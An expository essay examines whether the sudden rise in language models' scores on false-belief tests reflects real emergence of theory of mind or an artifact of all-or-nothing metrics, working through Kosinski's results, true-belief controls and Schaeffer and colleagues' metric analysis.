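# Is the sudden emergence of theory of mind in language models an artifact of evaluation metrics?

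## What false-belief tests measure and what counts as a sudden ability

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and intentions to others and to predict their behavior from them. Psychologists have studied it in children for decades, mostly with short stories in which a character believes something false. Large language models can now take the same tests. Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, found that older models solved none of his tasks while the newest solved three quarters of them. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that sudden jumps in language models' abilities mostly come from how the tests are scored. If a test gives no credit for getting closer to the right answer, a model can improve for a long time before its score rises, and the rise then looks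 sudden. The question is whether language models acquired theory of mind suddenly or the scoring made gradual progress look sudden.

### Two stories about a mistaken character

A false-belief task is a story in which a character holds a belief the reader knows to be wrong, followed by a question about what the character thinks or will do. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the classic one in 1983. A boy called Maxi leaves some chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. His mother, with Maxi out of sight, shifts it to a drawer. When Maxi comes back for his chocolate, where does he look? In the cupboard, of course, because that is where he thinks it is. Researchers call this an unexpected-transfer task. (The "Sally-Anne" story that turns up in many studies of language models has the same plot.)

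The test works only if Maxi is wrong about where the chocolate is. If he had watched his mother move it, a child could answer "drawer" just by reporting where the chocolate is, without considering what Maxi believes. When his belief is false, the answer shows whether the child is following the belief or the chocolate's actual location. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) describes the usual pattern: four- and five-year-olds often pass, while three-year-olds typically fail, naming the drawer rather than guessing at random.

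Psychologists had a similar dispute about children. Some argued that very young children already understood belief but that needlessly hard tests hid it. Wellman and colleagues pooled 178 studies to check. Task details affected the scores, but children still went from below chance to above chance during the preschool years, across countries and versions of the story. They concluded that the change was real and not an artifact of the tests.

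The other classic design is the unexpected-contents task, also known as the Smarties task after the candy in an early version. Kosinski wrote one for language models about a bag full of popcorn with a label that reads "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before, reads the label but doesn't look inside. She then phones a friend to say she has found a bag full of something, and the model should fill in "chocolate". A separate prompt, in which Sam opens the bag and looks, checks that the model has kept track of the popcorn. Experimenters run a similar check on children by asking where an object really is, and they often exclude those who get it wrong.

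### Why a false-belief story needs a true-belief twin

A model can pass both tests without understanding what Sam knows. It could assume that the character is always mistaken, or it could repeat whatever is written on the label whenever a sentence mentions Sam and the label together.

A true-belief control rules out these routes by changing the story just enough to make the character's belief correct. Kosinski wrote three such controls for each task. In the popcorn story, Sam looks into the bag before she reads the label, or the label is accurate, or a cousin calls to tell her what is in the bag and she believes it. In all three versions, the right answer is "popcorn." He also wrote a reversed copy of every story, with popcorn and chocolate swapped, to detect response bias, a tendency to give one kind of answer regardless of the story. A model biased toward the word "chocolate" will do well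 on one copy and badly on the other.

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) ran into this problem in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, which tested Olmo 2 13B, an openly available model, at many points during its training. Late in training, the model's accuracy on one set of false-belief stories suddenly rose, and at the same moments its accuracy on one set of true-belief stories suddenly dropped. Because these changes coincided, at least part of the false-belief gain looks like a shift in the model's default answer toward the place where the object started. Without the true-belief stories as controls, the gain would have looked like the sudden arrival of an ability.

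*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) separates two questions that people often confuse: whether a model's answers match human answers, and whether the computation that produces them matches the human one. The paper uses the mirror test as a comparison. In that test, an animal shows that it recognizes itself by touching a red dot on its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera registers a red dot, and the robot would pass, but we would learn nothing about self-recognition. Similarly, a false-belief score is direct evidence about a model's answers. Even if the model passes every control, the score is evidence about the underlying computation only as far as those controls rule out shortcuts like the robot's.

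### How a model takes the test

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, usually billions of numbers that are adjusted during training. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the parameters to make the model better at predicting the next token across an enormous body of text. Post-training is all the training after that. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how developers fine-tune the model on examples of instructions and good responses, then use reinforcement learning to make the kinds of output that human raters prefer more likely. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at a given point in training.

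"Scale" can mean a model's number of parameters, the amount of its training data, or its training compute, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOPs). A claim about scale needs to specify which, because these quantities tend to grow together but don't always. For example, DeepMind's Chinchilla model has a quarter as many parameters as its predecessor, Gopher, but used about as much compute.

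Researchers can test a model by reading what it writes or by looking at the probabilities it assigns to competing answers. Kosinski combined the two. He ended each prompt just before the word that would reveal the model's answer, and he generated 1,000 continuations of a prompt to estimate how often each word came up (to within about three percentage points at worst). Sampling is unnecessary with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because researchers can read the probabilities directly. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) ran 192 short passages through 41 such models and recorded the probabilities of the words for the object's starting and final places.

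### One answer under four metrics

A metric is the rule that turns outputs into a score. Take the Maxi story, and suppose a model gives probability 0.45 to "cupboard", which is right, and 0.55 to "drawer", which is wrong. (Real models also leave some probability for other words. Ignore that here.)

Exact match gives 1 if the output is identical to the correct answer and 0 otherwise. If the model writes its most probable word, "drawer", it gets 0. A correct answer also gets 0 if its wording differs from the answer key, such as "kitchen cupboard" when the key has only "cupboard".

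Multiple-choice accuracy gives 1 if the right option has the highest probability, and 0 if it doesn't. The score is 0 again.

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers. In base 2, which Rivière and colleagues use, that is

log₂(0.45 / 0.55) ≈ −0.29.

Zero would mean that the model favors neither answer. The small negative number means that it slightly favors the wrong one.

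The Brier score is a squared error. In the form that *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) uses, it adds up the squared gap between the model's probability and the truth for every option, and then averages over test items. For this one item it comes to

(1 − 0.45)² + (0 − 0.55)² = 0.605.

Lower Brier scores are better, with 0 for complete confidence in the right answer and 2 for complete confidence in a wrong one. When there are only two options, some researchers count only the right one, which halves the score.

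The table has the same item for four imaginary models, each more inclined toward the right answer than the one above it.

| Probability of "cupboard" | Exact match | Multiple-choice accuracy | Log-odds (base 2) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | −4.25 | 1.805 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0 | −0.29 | 0.605 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 1 | +0.29 | 0.405 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1 | +4.25 | 0.005 |

When the probability a model assigns to the correct answer rises from 0.05 to 0.45, the model has changed a lot, but exact match and accuracy stay at zero. A small further rise, from 0.45 to 0.55, takes both from zero to full marks. Log-odds and the Brier score are continuous metrics, meaning they change gradually with the model's output probabilities.

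Whether a continuous metric or accuracy is more useful depends on whether the question is how the model is changing or what it will do. A model whose probability for "cupboard" has risen from 0.05 to 0.45 in every such story has improved a lot, but it would still answer "drawer" every time.

Log-odds have one advantage specific to false-belief tests, because they let a researcher compare a story with its control. Suppose the model gives "cupboard" a probability of 0.45 (log-odds −0.29) when Maxi was outside during the move, and 0.10 (log-odds −3.17) when he watched it. The model fails the false-belief story on accuracy, but its probabilities depend on what Maxi saw. Trott and colleagues call this sensitivity to the character's knowledge and test for it separately from accuracy.

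Under all-or-nothing scoring, a task counts as solved only if every one of several answers is right; Kosinski required 16 correct answers per task. Every test also has a resolution, the smallest difference in performance it can detect. With 40 tasks, each either solved or not, the resolution is 2.5 percentage points.

### What "emergent" means

A sudden ability is usually called "emergent". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definition, that an ability is emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present ...", so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One of the paper's examples is a set of arithmetic problems such as three-digit addition. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then scores rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs,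 in a model with 13 billion parameters. Scores for Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at about 10²³ FLOPs and 68 billion parameters.

Schaeffer and colleagues split the idea of a sudden ability into two properties. Sharpness means that the ability goes from absent to present almost at once. Unpredictability means that nobody could have predicted the scale at which this would happen. The two often occur together, but they don't have to. For example, water starts to boil abruptly, but at a predictable temperature.

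Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is a good example of how even a model's developers can fail to predict the effect of scale. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when given one worked example, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general design with 540 billion parameters, and it beat chance, so more scale was enough.

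Later accounts often omit two qualifications that Wei and colleagues made. First, the scale at which an ability appears can differ between models. A 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance on 14 tasks where much larger models from other families did not, possibly because its training data was better. Second, scoring long answers by exact match can make small, steady gains look like emergence. Wei and colleagues thought this was at best an incomplete explanation, since jumps also appeared on classification tasks.

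Others define emergence differently. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) collects several competing definitions, including a stricter one that requires evidence of a new mechanism inside the model and a loose, popular one that covers anything a model learns without explicit training for it. The loose definition causes confusion here because it doesn't require an ability to appear suddenly. When Kosinski suggests that theory of mind may have "spontaneously emerged", he mainly means that nobody engineered it, which could also be true of an ability that grew slowly and visibly.

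### Sudden across what?

After the metric and the definition are fixed, a jump still has to be measured along some axis, and studies of language models use three different ones.

The 2022 definition is based on comparing models of different sizes. Researchers take models from one family that differ in parameters or training compute, test each finished model, and plot the scores. Each point is a separate model, and there may be very few points. When Schaeffer and colleagues did their analysis, outsiders could query GPT-3 models in four sizes, and the largest was 26 times the size of the second largest. A steep line between those two points could reflect either a sudden jump or a gradual improvement across the untested sizes in between.

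An ability can appear suddenly during one model's training, where the number of parameters stays fixed and researchers test successive checkpoints. The standard example is induction heads, components that let a model continue a repeated pattern (after seeing A B C and then A B, it predicts C). In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe these forming within a narrow window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. The models' ability to use earlier text improved sharply in the same window, while the overall training curve showed only a small bump.

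Either sort of jump can occur without the other. Suppose every model in a family acquires an ability abruptly during training, the larger ones sooner. They all have it by the end of training, so a comparison of the finished models shows no jump. Or suppose a large model acquires the ability slowly over its whole training, while the smaller models in its family lack the capacity to begin. A comparison of the finished models then shows a jump, even though none of them improved abruptly during training.

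**Between released products.** Kosinski's headline comparison is between a GPT-3 model from November 2022, which solved 20% of the tasks, and ChatGPT-4 in June 2023, which solved 75%. Between two releases, a company may change the number of parameters, the training data and the post-training all at once, and Trott and colleagues point out that most providers of closed models disclose none of these. Without this information, nobody can tell how the products compare in scale, so the 2022 definition can't be applied. Scale is also not the only possible explanation for the improvement. Rivière and colleagues found that post-training markedly improved Olmo 2 13B's accuracy on the false-belief stories that never mention what the character thinks, although the number of parameters stayed the same.

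## The case that theory of mind appeared suddenly

Berti and colleagues recount that in 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues found that a language model's overall prediction error falls smoothly as developers add parameters and training data, while its scores on particular tasks often jump suddenly. Wei and colleagues then collected examples of these jumps from five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. They plotted each model's score on a task against the compute used to train it. Many of the tasks came from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. On many tasks, the smaller models did no better than guessing, while the largest did far better.

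One example is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model answers questions truthfully. Of the four Gopher models, the three smaller ones, with up to 7.1 billion parameters, did no better than chance, while the largest, with 280 billion, scored more than 20% above chance. This large jump happened across a forty-fold gap in size, with no model in between.

Wei and colleagues went through 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand and marked the ones where scores stayed near chance and then jumped. "Social reasoning" and "emotional understanding" were among the five topic labels with the highest share of jumps. This is weak evidence, because most labels covered fewer than twenty tasks and Wei and colleagues saw no clear trend in which kinds of task jumped. Still, it made it plausible that theory of mind would also emerge suddenly.

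Critics soon blamed the metrics. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replied that strict metrics are often the ones people care about. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 is no use to them. (The same could be said of false-belief tests, where a model that has to predict where Maxi will look must name the cupboard.) Other critics argued that the jumps would disappear if researchers tested more model sizes. Wei agreed that the curve might then look smooth, but argued that it would still be flat up to some size and rise after that, and that nobody could predict the rise by extending the flat part.

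Wei also argued that a smoother metric doesn't always remove the jump. On a BIG-Bench task that asks the model to transliterate from the phonetic alphabet, even the curve for cross-entropy loss, a continuous metric based on the probability of the right answer, bent sharply at a certain model size. This argument is weaker because Wei and colleagues checked the loss on six tasks, and on all six it was already improving among models whose scores were still flat. Wei granted that a smooth metric would be very significant if it could predict when a score would rise sharply, but at the time he had seen no substantial evidence that one could.

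### Forty tasks with sixteen prompts each

In February 2023, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) reported tests of nine models on 20 unexpected-contents and 20 unexpected-transfer tasks. Research assistants who didn't know the hypothesis wrote new stories, because the models might have seen the classic ones during training. Models with up to 6.7 billion parameters solved almost none of the tasks. The newest model, GPT-3-davinci-003, solved about 93%, which Kosinski compared to the performance of nine-year-old children.

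That version had no true-belief controls. Kosinski later added them and corrected the stories on reviewers' advice, and the journal *PNAS* published the study in 2024. Each task in the final study has eight stories, including the controls and the reversed copies. Each story comes with one prompt about what is really true and one about what the character believes, so a model must get all 16 answers right.

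The table gives the scores from the first preprint and the final study. The dates and sizes are the ones Kosinski lists.

| Model | Date | Parameters | First preprint | Final study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1, GPT-2 and three smaller GPT-3 models | 2018–2020 | 117 million to 6.7 billion | about 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3-davinci-001 | May 2020 | 175 billion | about 30% | 0% |
| BLOOM (an open model) | July 2022 | 176 billion | about 30% | 0% |
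| GPT-3-davinci-002 | January 2022 | 175 billion | 70% | 5% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | November 2022 | 175 billion | about 93% | 20% |
| ChatGPT-3.5-turbo | March 2023 | 175 billion | not tested | 20% |
| ChatGPT-4 | June 2023 | unknown | not tested | 75% |

ChatGPT-4 solved 18 of the 20 contents tasks (90%) and 12 of the 20 transfer tasks (60%). With only 40 tasks, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from about 60% to 86% for ChatGPT-4 overall and from about 10% to 35% for the two models at 20%. These intervals don't overlap, so the last step up is too big to be explained by which stories the assistants happened to write. The difference between 0% and 5% is only two tasks and could easily be noise.

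The comparisons with children are much looser. In the final study, Kosinski matched ChatGPT-4's score of 75% to that of six-year-olds. But davinci-003 fell from a nine-year-old's level in the first preprint to a three-year-old's in the August 2023 version, mostly because the test was harder. It solved 35% of the tasks in that version. Children also usually have toys or pictures to help them, which the models lack, and they don't have to get every variant of a story right to earn credit.

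Other researchers have also found that GPT-4 does well on theory of mind tests. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 1,907 people and found GPT-4 at or above the human level on false beliefs. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) used harder questions about nested beliefs, such as "I think that you believe that she knows". Overall, GPT-4 reached the adult level and Google's Flan-PaLM came close. So the high scores don't depend on Kosinski's particular stories or on one company's models, though neither result shows how quickly the ability appeared.

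### Following a belief through the story

A pass or a fail is little evidence of what a model picked up from the story. So Kosinski also gave the newest model one story of each type, one sentence at a time, and recorded the probabilities of the two competing answers after each sentence. The first preprint describes the results for davinci-003.

In the popcorn story, the model had to fill in what Sam loves eating, in a sentence saying that this is why she is delighted to find the bag. At first, when it had read only that the bag was full of popcorn, it favored "popcorn". After the story added that the label reads "chocolate" and that Sam has never seen the bag before, each word had a probability of about 50%. Once the story said that Sam can't see inside, "chocolate" rose to about 80%. When she finally opened the bag, the model switched back to "popcorn" with near certainty. Its answers about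 what was really in the bag remained "popcorn" throughout.

The transfer story has a similar pattern. John puts a cat in a basket, and the model gives an 80% probability that he will look for it there. Mark then moves the cat to a box while John is watching, and the probability of "basket" drops to 10%. John puts the cat back and leaves, and Mark moves it again. This time the model still predicts that John will look in the basket. Mark's two moves differ only in whether John sees them. A rule such as "people look where they last put things" would have given "basket" both times.

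Kosinski also checked whether the model was just counting words. He shuffled the words of each story into 10,000 random orders and asked the same questions. The model gave the correct set of three answers for 3% of the shuffled popcorn stories and 11% of the shuffled cat stories, below the 12.5% expected from choosing between the two words at random. So the model's answers depend on the order of events.

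This is the best evidence in the study that the model's predictions depended on what the character had seen, at least in these two stories. It is not evidence of a sudden change, because the first preprint traces only davinci-003's predictions, and an older model that failed the tasks might have shown a weaker version of the same pattern.

### Why learning language might be enough

Kosinski argues that language models could have acquired a theory of mind by learning to predict text, even though nobody set out to give them one. People's writing is full of characters who believe, want and doubt things, and he says a model can't predict such text well without keeping track of who believes what. For example, to understand the sentence "Virginie believes that Floriane thinks that Akasha is happy," a reader has to recognize that Akasha may not be happy, and that Floriane may not even think so.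 In an interview quoted in PsyPost's *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability* (2025), Kosinski extended the argument to reasoning, personality and emotion. People draw on all of these when they produce language, he said, so a model that predicts their words must model those processes too.

He supports this with evidence that people who grow up with very little exposure to language acquire theory of mind late, and that people who know more words for mental states tend to do better on tests of it. There are also precedents in AI. Image-recognition models have learned to count, and next-word predictors have learned to translate, without being trained to.

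Kosinski considers one main alternative, that the models exploit patterns in language that nobody has noticed. He thinks this would be extraordinary, because psychologists would then have to ask whether people also pass the tests without theory of mind. But a test that works well for four-year-olds can still be poor evidence about a system trained on billions of words, which may have shortcuts that no child has. Tomer Ullman's *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) answered "Probably not" to the question of whether theory of mind had emerged, because small changes to the stories led the models to fail.

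The revised preprint of *Theory of Mind Might Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) adds a philosophical argument. Kosinski imagines replacing every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain with a tiny room, where a clerk follows written instructions for passing on signals. No clerk understands Chinese, but Kosinski thinks the whole network does, and that it has theory of mind. A single room clearly has neither, so theory of mind has to appear somewhere between one room and the full brain. He leaves it to the reader to decide whether current models have reached that point.

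Even if all of this is right, it explains why the ability might appear without anyone planning it, but not why it would appear suddenly. Prediction error falls smoothly as models grow, so if theory of mind comes from getting better at predicting text, it could just as well have developed gradually.

### Did the models get bigger?

The table can be read as showing that theory of mind depends on model size. *Making sense of transformer success*, a 2025 article, interprets Kosinski's earlier results this way: no theory of mind below 100 billion parameters, the level of a three-year-old at 175 billion, and that of a seven-year-old at over a trillion.

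The table doesn't support this. It lists four models at 175 billion parameters, and they scored 0%, 5%, 20% and 20% in the final study. The known difference between them is their training. According to OpenAI's description, relayed by a commenter on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a forum post about these models, OpenAI fine-tuned davinci-002 on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that raters had given top marks, and trained davinci-003 using reinforcement learning from human feedback. The pretraining data may also have differed.

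Even the figure of 175 billion is an estimate. EleutherAI, an open research group, arrived at it by comparing the test scores of four early OpenAI commercial models with those in the GPT-3 paper. The largest, Davinci, came within 1.5 percentage points of the published 175-billion-parameter model on all four accuracy tests. EleutherAI called the match suggestive but not "ironclad". The comparison did not include davinci-002, davinci-003 or ChatGPT-3.5-turbo, so using the figure for them assumes that they are the same size as the original Davinci.

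ChatGPT-4 is harder still to place because OpenAI hasn't disclosed its size. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* gives a reported figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for the original GPT-4, which may be right. Newer models aren't always larger, though. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* estimates that GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, is about an eighth of GPT-4's size, but warns that this estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

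The study comes close to a proper scaling comparison only with the four GPT-3 models that Kosinski dates to May 2020, where the main difference is size, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. In the first preprint, the three smaller models solved almost none of the tasks and the largest solved about 30%, a pattern like the curves that Wei and colleagues collected. In the final study, which used a stricter test, the largest model solved none either, so performance did not rise with size.

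Someone who believes in a size threshold could reply that post-training helps only large models. Wei and colleagues offer some support for this, describing an experiment in which fine-tuning on instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only at around 100 billion. But another group soon got similar benefits in a model with 11 billion. Testing the idea on false beliefs would require a small model with the same training as davinci-003, and Kosinski's set of models doesn't include one.

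Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, think the jump from ChatGPT-3.5-turbo to ChatGPT-4 is so sudden that developers probably trained the newer models on theory-of-mind tasks. They suggest checking this by making the container in the story transparent, so that the character can see what is inside. A model that has merely learned the usual pattern will still say that the character is wrong about the contents. This is a good test, but the jump alone doesn't favor their explanation over any other change that OpenAI made between the two models.

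The case for sudden emergence holds up only as a claim about how quickly scores rose over time. Between January 2022 and June 2023, the best score among OpenAI's models in Kosinski's set rose from 5% to 75%. But the table has only two other OpenAI models from that period, and it can't show whether the ability jumped as models grew or during the training of any one of them. Kosinski's wording also became more cautious. The first preprint's title described theory of mind as emerging "spontaneously". The abstract in *PNAS* calls it a possible "unintended by-product" of better language skills, and the final text describes the trend across the models as "gradual improvement".

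## The case that the scoring creates the jump

The share of Kosinski's tasks on which a model got all 16 answers right rose from 20% for ChatGPT-3.5-turbo to 75% for ChatGPT-4. Schaeffer and colleagues argue, using a few lines of algebra, that such a score can rise sharply even while the model improves at an even pace. They then test the argument by rescoring models that seemed to jump. None of their tests involved theory of mind, but the algebra also applies to false-belief tasks.

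### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

For each token, a language model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Averaged over a large body of text, the loss falls along a power law as developers add parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the same is true of the tokens in a task's answers, so that for a model with N parameters

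loss(N) = (N/c)^α,

where c is a positive constant and α a negative one. (The exact formula isn't essential. They only need the loss to fall smoothly.) Undoing the logarithm gives the probability that the model gets one token right:

p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α).

This rises smoothly toward 1. Now suppose that the right answer is L tokens long and the metric is exact match. Every token has to be right, so if errors on different tokens are independent,

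exact match ≈ p^L.

An alternative metric is token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one. If the only errors are wrong tokens, each of the L tokens needs replacing with probability 1 − p, so

edit distance ≈ L(1 − p).

Edit distance changes linearly with p, while the exact-match score is p raised to the power L. The table shows both metrics for a hypothetical family of models whose loss halves with every tenfold increase in parameters, on a task with five-token answers.

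| Parameters | Loss per token | p | Exact match | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 100 million | 0.8 | 45% | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| 1 billion | 0.4 | 67% | 14% | 1.6 |
| 10 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 100 billion | 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |

From the first row to the second, p more than doubles and the edit distance falls the most, but exact match stays close to zero. On a test with 100 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score 0. The test would need about 3,000 questions for that model's expected number of successes to reach one.

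The scores in the exact-match column start out nearly flat and then climb, but they still don't jump. Schaeffer and colleagues list two other things that help make the climb look like a jump: too few test questions to tell a small success rate from zero, and too few large models. Someone who tested only the models with 10 million, 100 million and 100 billion parameters would get scores of about 0%, 2% and 61%, and the ability would seem to have appeared suddenly.

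The derivation makes two assumptions that could fail. One is independence, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false and use only as an approximation. The more important one is that the loss on the task in question falls smoothly. Scaling laws describe the average loss over all kinds of text, and stories about mistaken characters are a tiny part of that text. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes a model of learning in which a language model picks up separate skills one at a time, starting with those needed most often in text. The average loss can fall smoothly because each skill contributes only a little to it, even though each rare skill arrives suddenly. The derivation therefore shows that a metric can produce a jump on its own. Whether it did so in the published cases depends on how the models' outputs score under other metrics.

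### Rescoring models that seemed to jump

Schaeffer and colleagues started with arithmetic, one of the best-known emergent abilities. They had four sizes of GPT-3 multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Under exact match, the familiar jump appeared on answers of four or five digits. Then they scored the same outputs by edit distance, and performance improved steadily with the number of parameters.

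They also went back to exact match and wrote more test questions, to measure accuracy more finely. Every model, including the smallest, now scored above chance. This may be their strongest result against the claim of emergence, because an emergent ability is usually defined as one that smaller models lack, and here the smaller models had it at a rate too low for the earlier tests to detect. The evidence that the improvement was smooth is weaker, since it comes from only four models, the largest of which is 26 times the size of the next.

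For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues had to work from results that others had published. They went through BIG-Bench using an "emergence score" that its developers had devised:

emergence score = ± (best score − worst score) / √(median squared change between neighboring sizes),

with a minus sign if the best score came from a smaller model than the worst one. The score is high when nearly all of the improvement comes in one step. Of the 39 metrics that BIG-Bench tasks prefer, at most five had any high scores. In the list of jumps that Wei and colleagues had marked by hand, over 92% came from just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy.

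That percentage is weaker evidence than it seems, because if 92% of all BIG-Bench results used those two metrics, we'd expect them to account for about 92% of the jumps whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this objection by noting that BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, and that the jumps don't appear under the other metrics. They also point out that with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, a few combinations would probably look like jumps by chance.

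Schaeffer and colleagues tested this more directly on Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs are available through BIG-Bench. They picked tasks on which LaMDA's performance jumped under multiple-choice accuracy. When they rescored the outputs with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared.

This does show that something was improving before accuracy rose, but not necessarily the ability to pick the right answer. Suppose a small model gives one of two answers a probability of 0.9 and is right half the time. Its Brier score, summed over both options, averages 0.82. A larger model that gives each answer 0.5 scores 0.50, which is much better, but only because it is less confident, not because it is better at identifying the right answer. A steadily improving Brier score is therefore weaker evidence of a growing ability than steadily rising log-odds for the right answer would be.

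If metrics can create jumps, it should be possible to produce one where nobody has seen one before. Schaeffer and colleagues did this with image models, for which they knew of no reports of sudden abilities. One set of networks compressed small photographs and then reconstructed them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when they counted only the images whose error was below a cutoff, the larger networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They got a similar result with networks that read handwritten digits, by giving credit only when a network correctly classified every digit in a group of up to five.

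These experiments show that a researcher can manufacture a jump that looks just like the published ones, but a real sudden change would look the same under those metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some of the reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and they allow that others might appear abruptly. They couldn't query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, which were private at the time.

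### A pass mark on a single choice

The p^L formula can't explain the LaMDA jumps, because a multiple-choice question takes only one answer. It also doesn't apply to a single false-belief prompt, where the model chooses between "basket" and "box". The result there changes at the threshold where the right answer becomes more probable than the wrong one. Zhao gives the simplest case, a hidden score that rises steadily with scale (the number of parameters or the amount of training) and a test that shows only whether the score has passed some mark.

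A real test has many questions, and they won't all cross the line together. How sudden the overall change looks depends on how much the questions differ. Suppose the model's log-odds for the right answer vary from question to question along a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. Accuracy is the share of questions with log-odds above zero, which is

accuracy ≈ Φ(m/s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

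With base-2 logarithms, if m rises from −0.5 to 0.5, the probability of the right answer on a typical question rises modestly, from 41% to 59%. The same rise in m takes accuracy from 0% to 100% if s is 0.1, which makes the questions nearly interchangeable, but only from 40% to 60% if s is 2.

So two research groups could test the same models and disagree about whether there was a jump, just because one had written more varied questions. This matters for false-belief tests because they tend to be built from a template. Forty copies of the Maxi story with different names and foods would probably have very similar log-odds, so the score would jump as the models improved. The score would climb more slowly on a set that mixed easy and hard stories, long and short.

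The threshold explains another common pattern less well, though. When the questions are very similar and m is negative, the model picks the wrong answer nearly every time, so accuracy starts near zero. Many published jumps on two-way choices, such as the one on Word in Context, start from chance instead. At chance, m is about zero, and if it rose steadily from there, accuracy would too, with no flat stretch.

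Zhao describes how averaging over different kinds of question can produce the flat stretch. On a test that is half true-belief stories and half false-belief stories, accuracy on the false-belief half might rise from 10% to 40% as the models grow, while accuracy on the true-belief half falls from 90% to 60%. The average would stay at 50% throughout. If true-belief accuracy then stopped falling, the average would start to climb, and the models would seem to have only just begun to learn. Reporting the two halves separately would show that false-belief accuracy had been rising all along.

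### What sixteen right answers require

Kosinski's rule works like exact match on a sixteen-token answer. If a model answers each prompt correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it solves a fraction p^16 of the tasks. We can invert this formula to estimate p from the published scores.

| Model | Tasks solved | Implied accuracy per prompt | The same, if the model gets every factual prompt right |
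|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-davinci-002 | 5% | 83% | 69% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo | 20% | 90% | 82% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 75% | 98% | 96% |

Half of the prompts only ask what is really in the bag or where the cat really is, and these are probably easier. If a model gets all eight of them right, all its errors are on the eight prompts about belief. The last column shows what its accuracy on the belief prompts would be in that case.

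Either way, the progression looks much more even than 5%, 20% and 75%. A model that answered 75% of prompts correctly would solve only 1% of tasks on average, or 0.4 out of 40, and would score exactly zero about two times in three. A model that flipped a coin for every answer would also score zero, so a zero from one of the older models in the study could mean that it was guessing or that it was right three times out of four.

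But scoring does not fully explain the last jump. Going from 90% to 98% cut the errors from about 10 per 100 prompts to about 2. Counted in errors, this was a bigger improvement than the previous step, from davinci-002 to davinci-003, which cut them from 17 to 10. How big the step looks depends on whether we count successes or errors, and neither choice is obviously right.

All-or-nothing scoring also affects the correlation Kosinski found between the models' scores on the contents tasks and the transfer tasks. The correlation was almost perfect (0.98), and he took it as a sign that a single ability was behind both. But seven of the 11 models scored zero on both kinds of task, and ChatGPT-4 scored far above them on both, which makes a high correlation hard to avoid. Accuracy per prompt would be a better test of whether there is a single ability, since it would show differences among the models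 that all-or-nothing scoring puts at zero.

### Why davinci-003's score fell

The p^16 calculation assumes that errors are independent, but davinci-003's scores look at first like evidence that they weren't. The model solved about 90% of the original tasks. Its score fell to 60% when Kosinski revised the stories and to 20% when he added the true-belief controls. A natural explanation is that davinci-003 made a systematic error, such as assuming that characters are always mistaken, and that the controls exposed it.

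The number of prompts behind each score is evidence against this reading of the second fall. To get its 60%, davinci-003 had to answer only four prompts correctly per task, two about the false-belief story and two about its reversed copy. Adding the controls raised this to 16. If the model was exactly as good on the controls as on the false-belief stories, and its errors were independent, its score should have dropped to 0.6^4, or 13%. It scored 20%, solving eight tasks instead of the expected five or so. A model that always answered as if the character's belief was false would have solved none.

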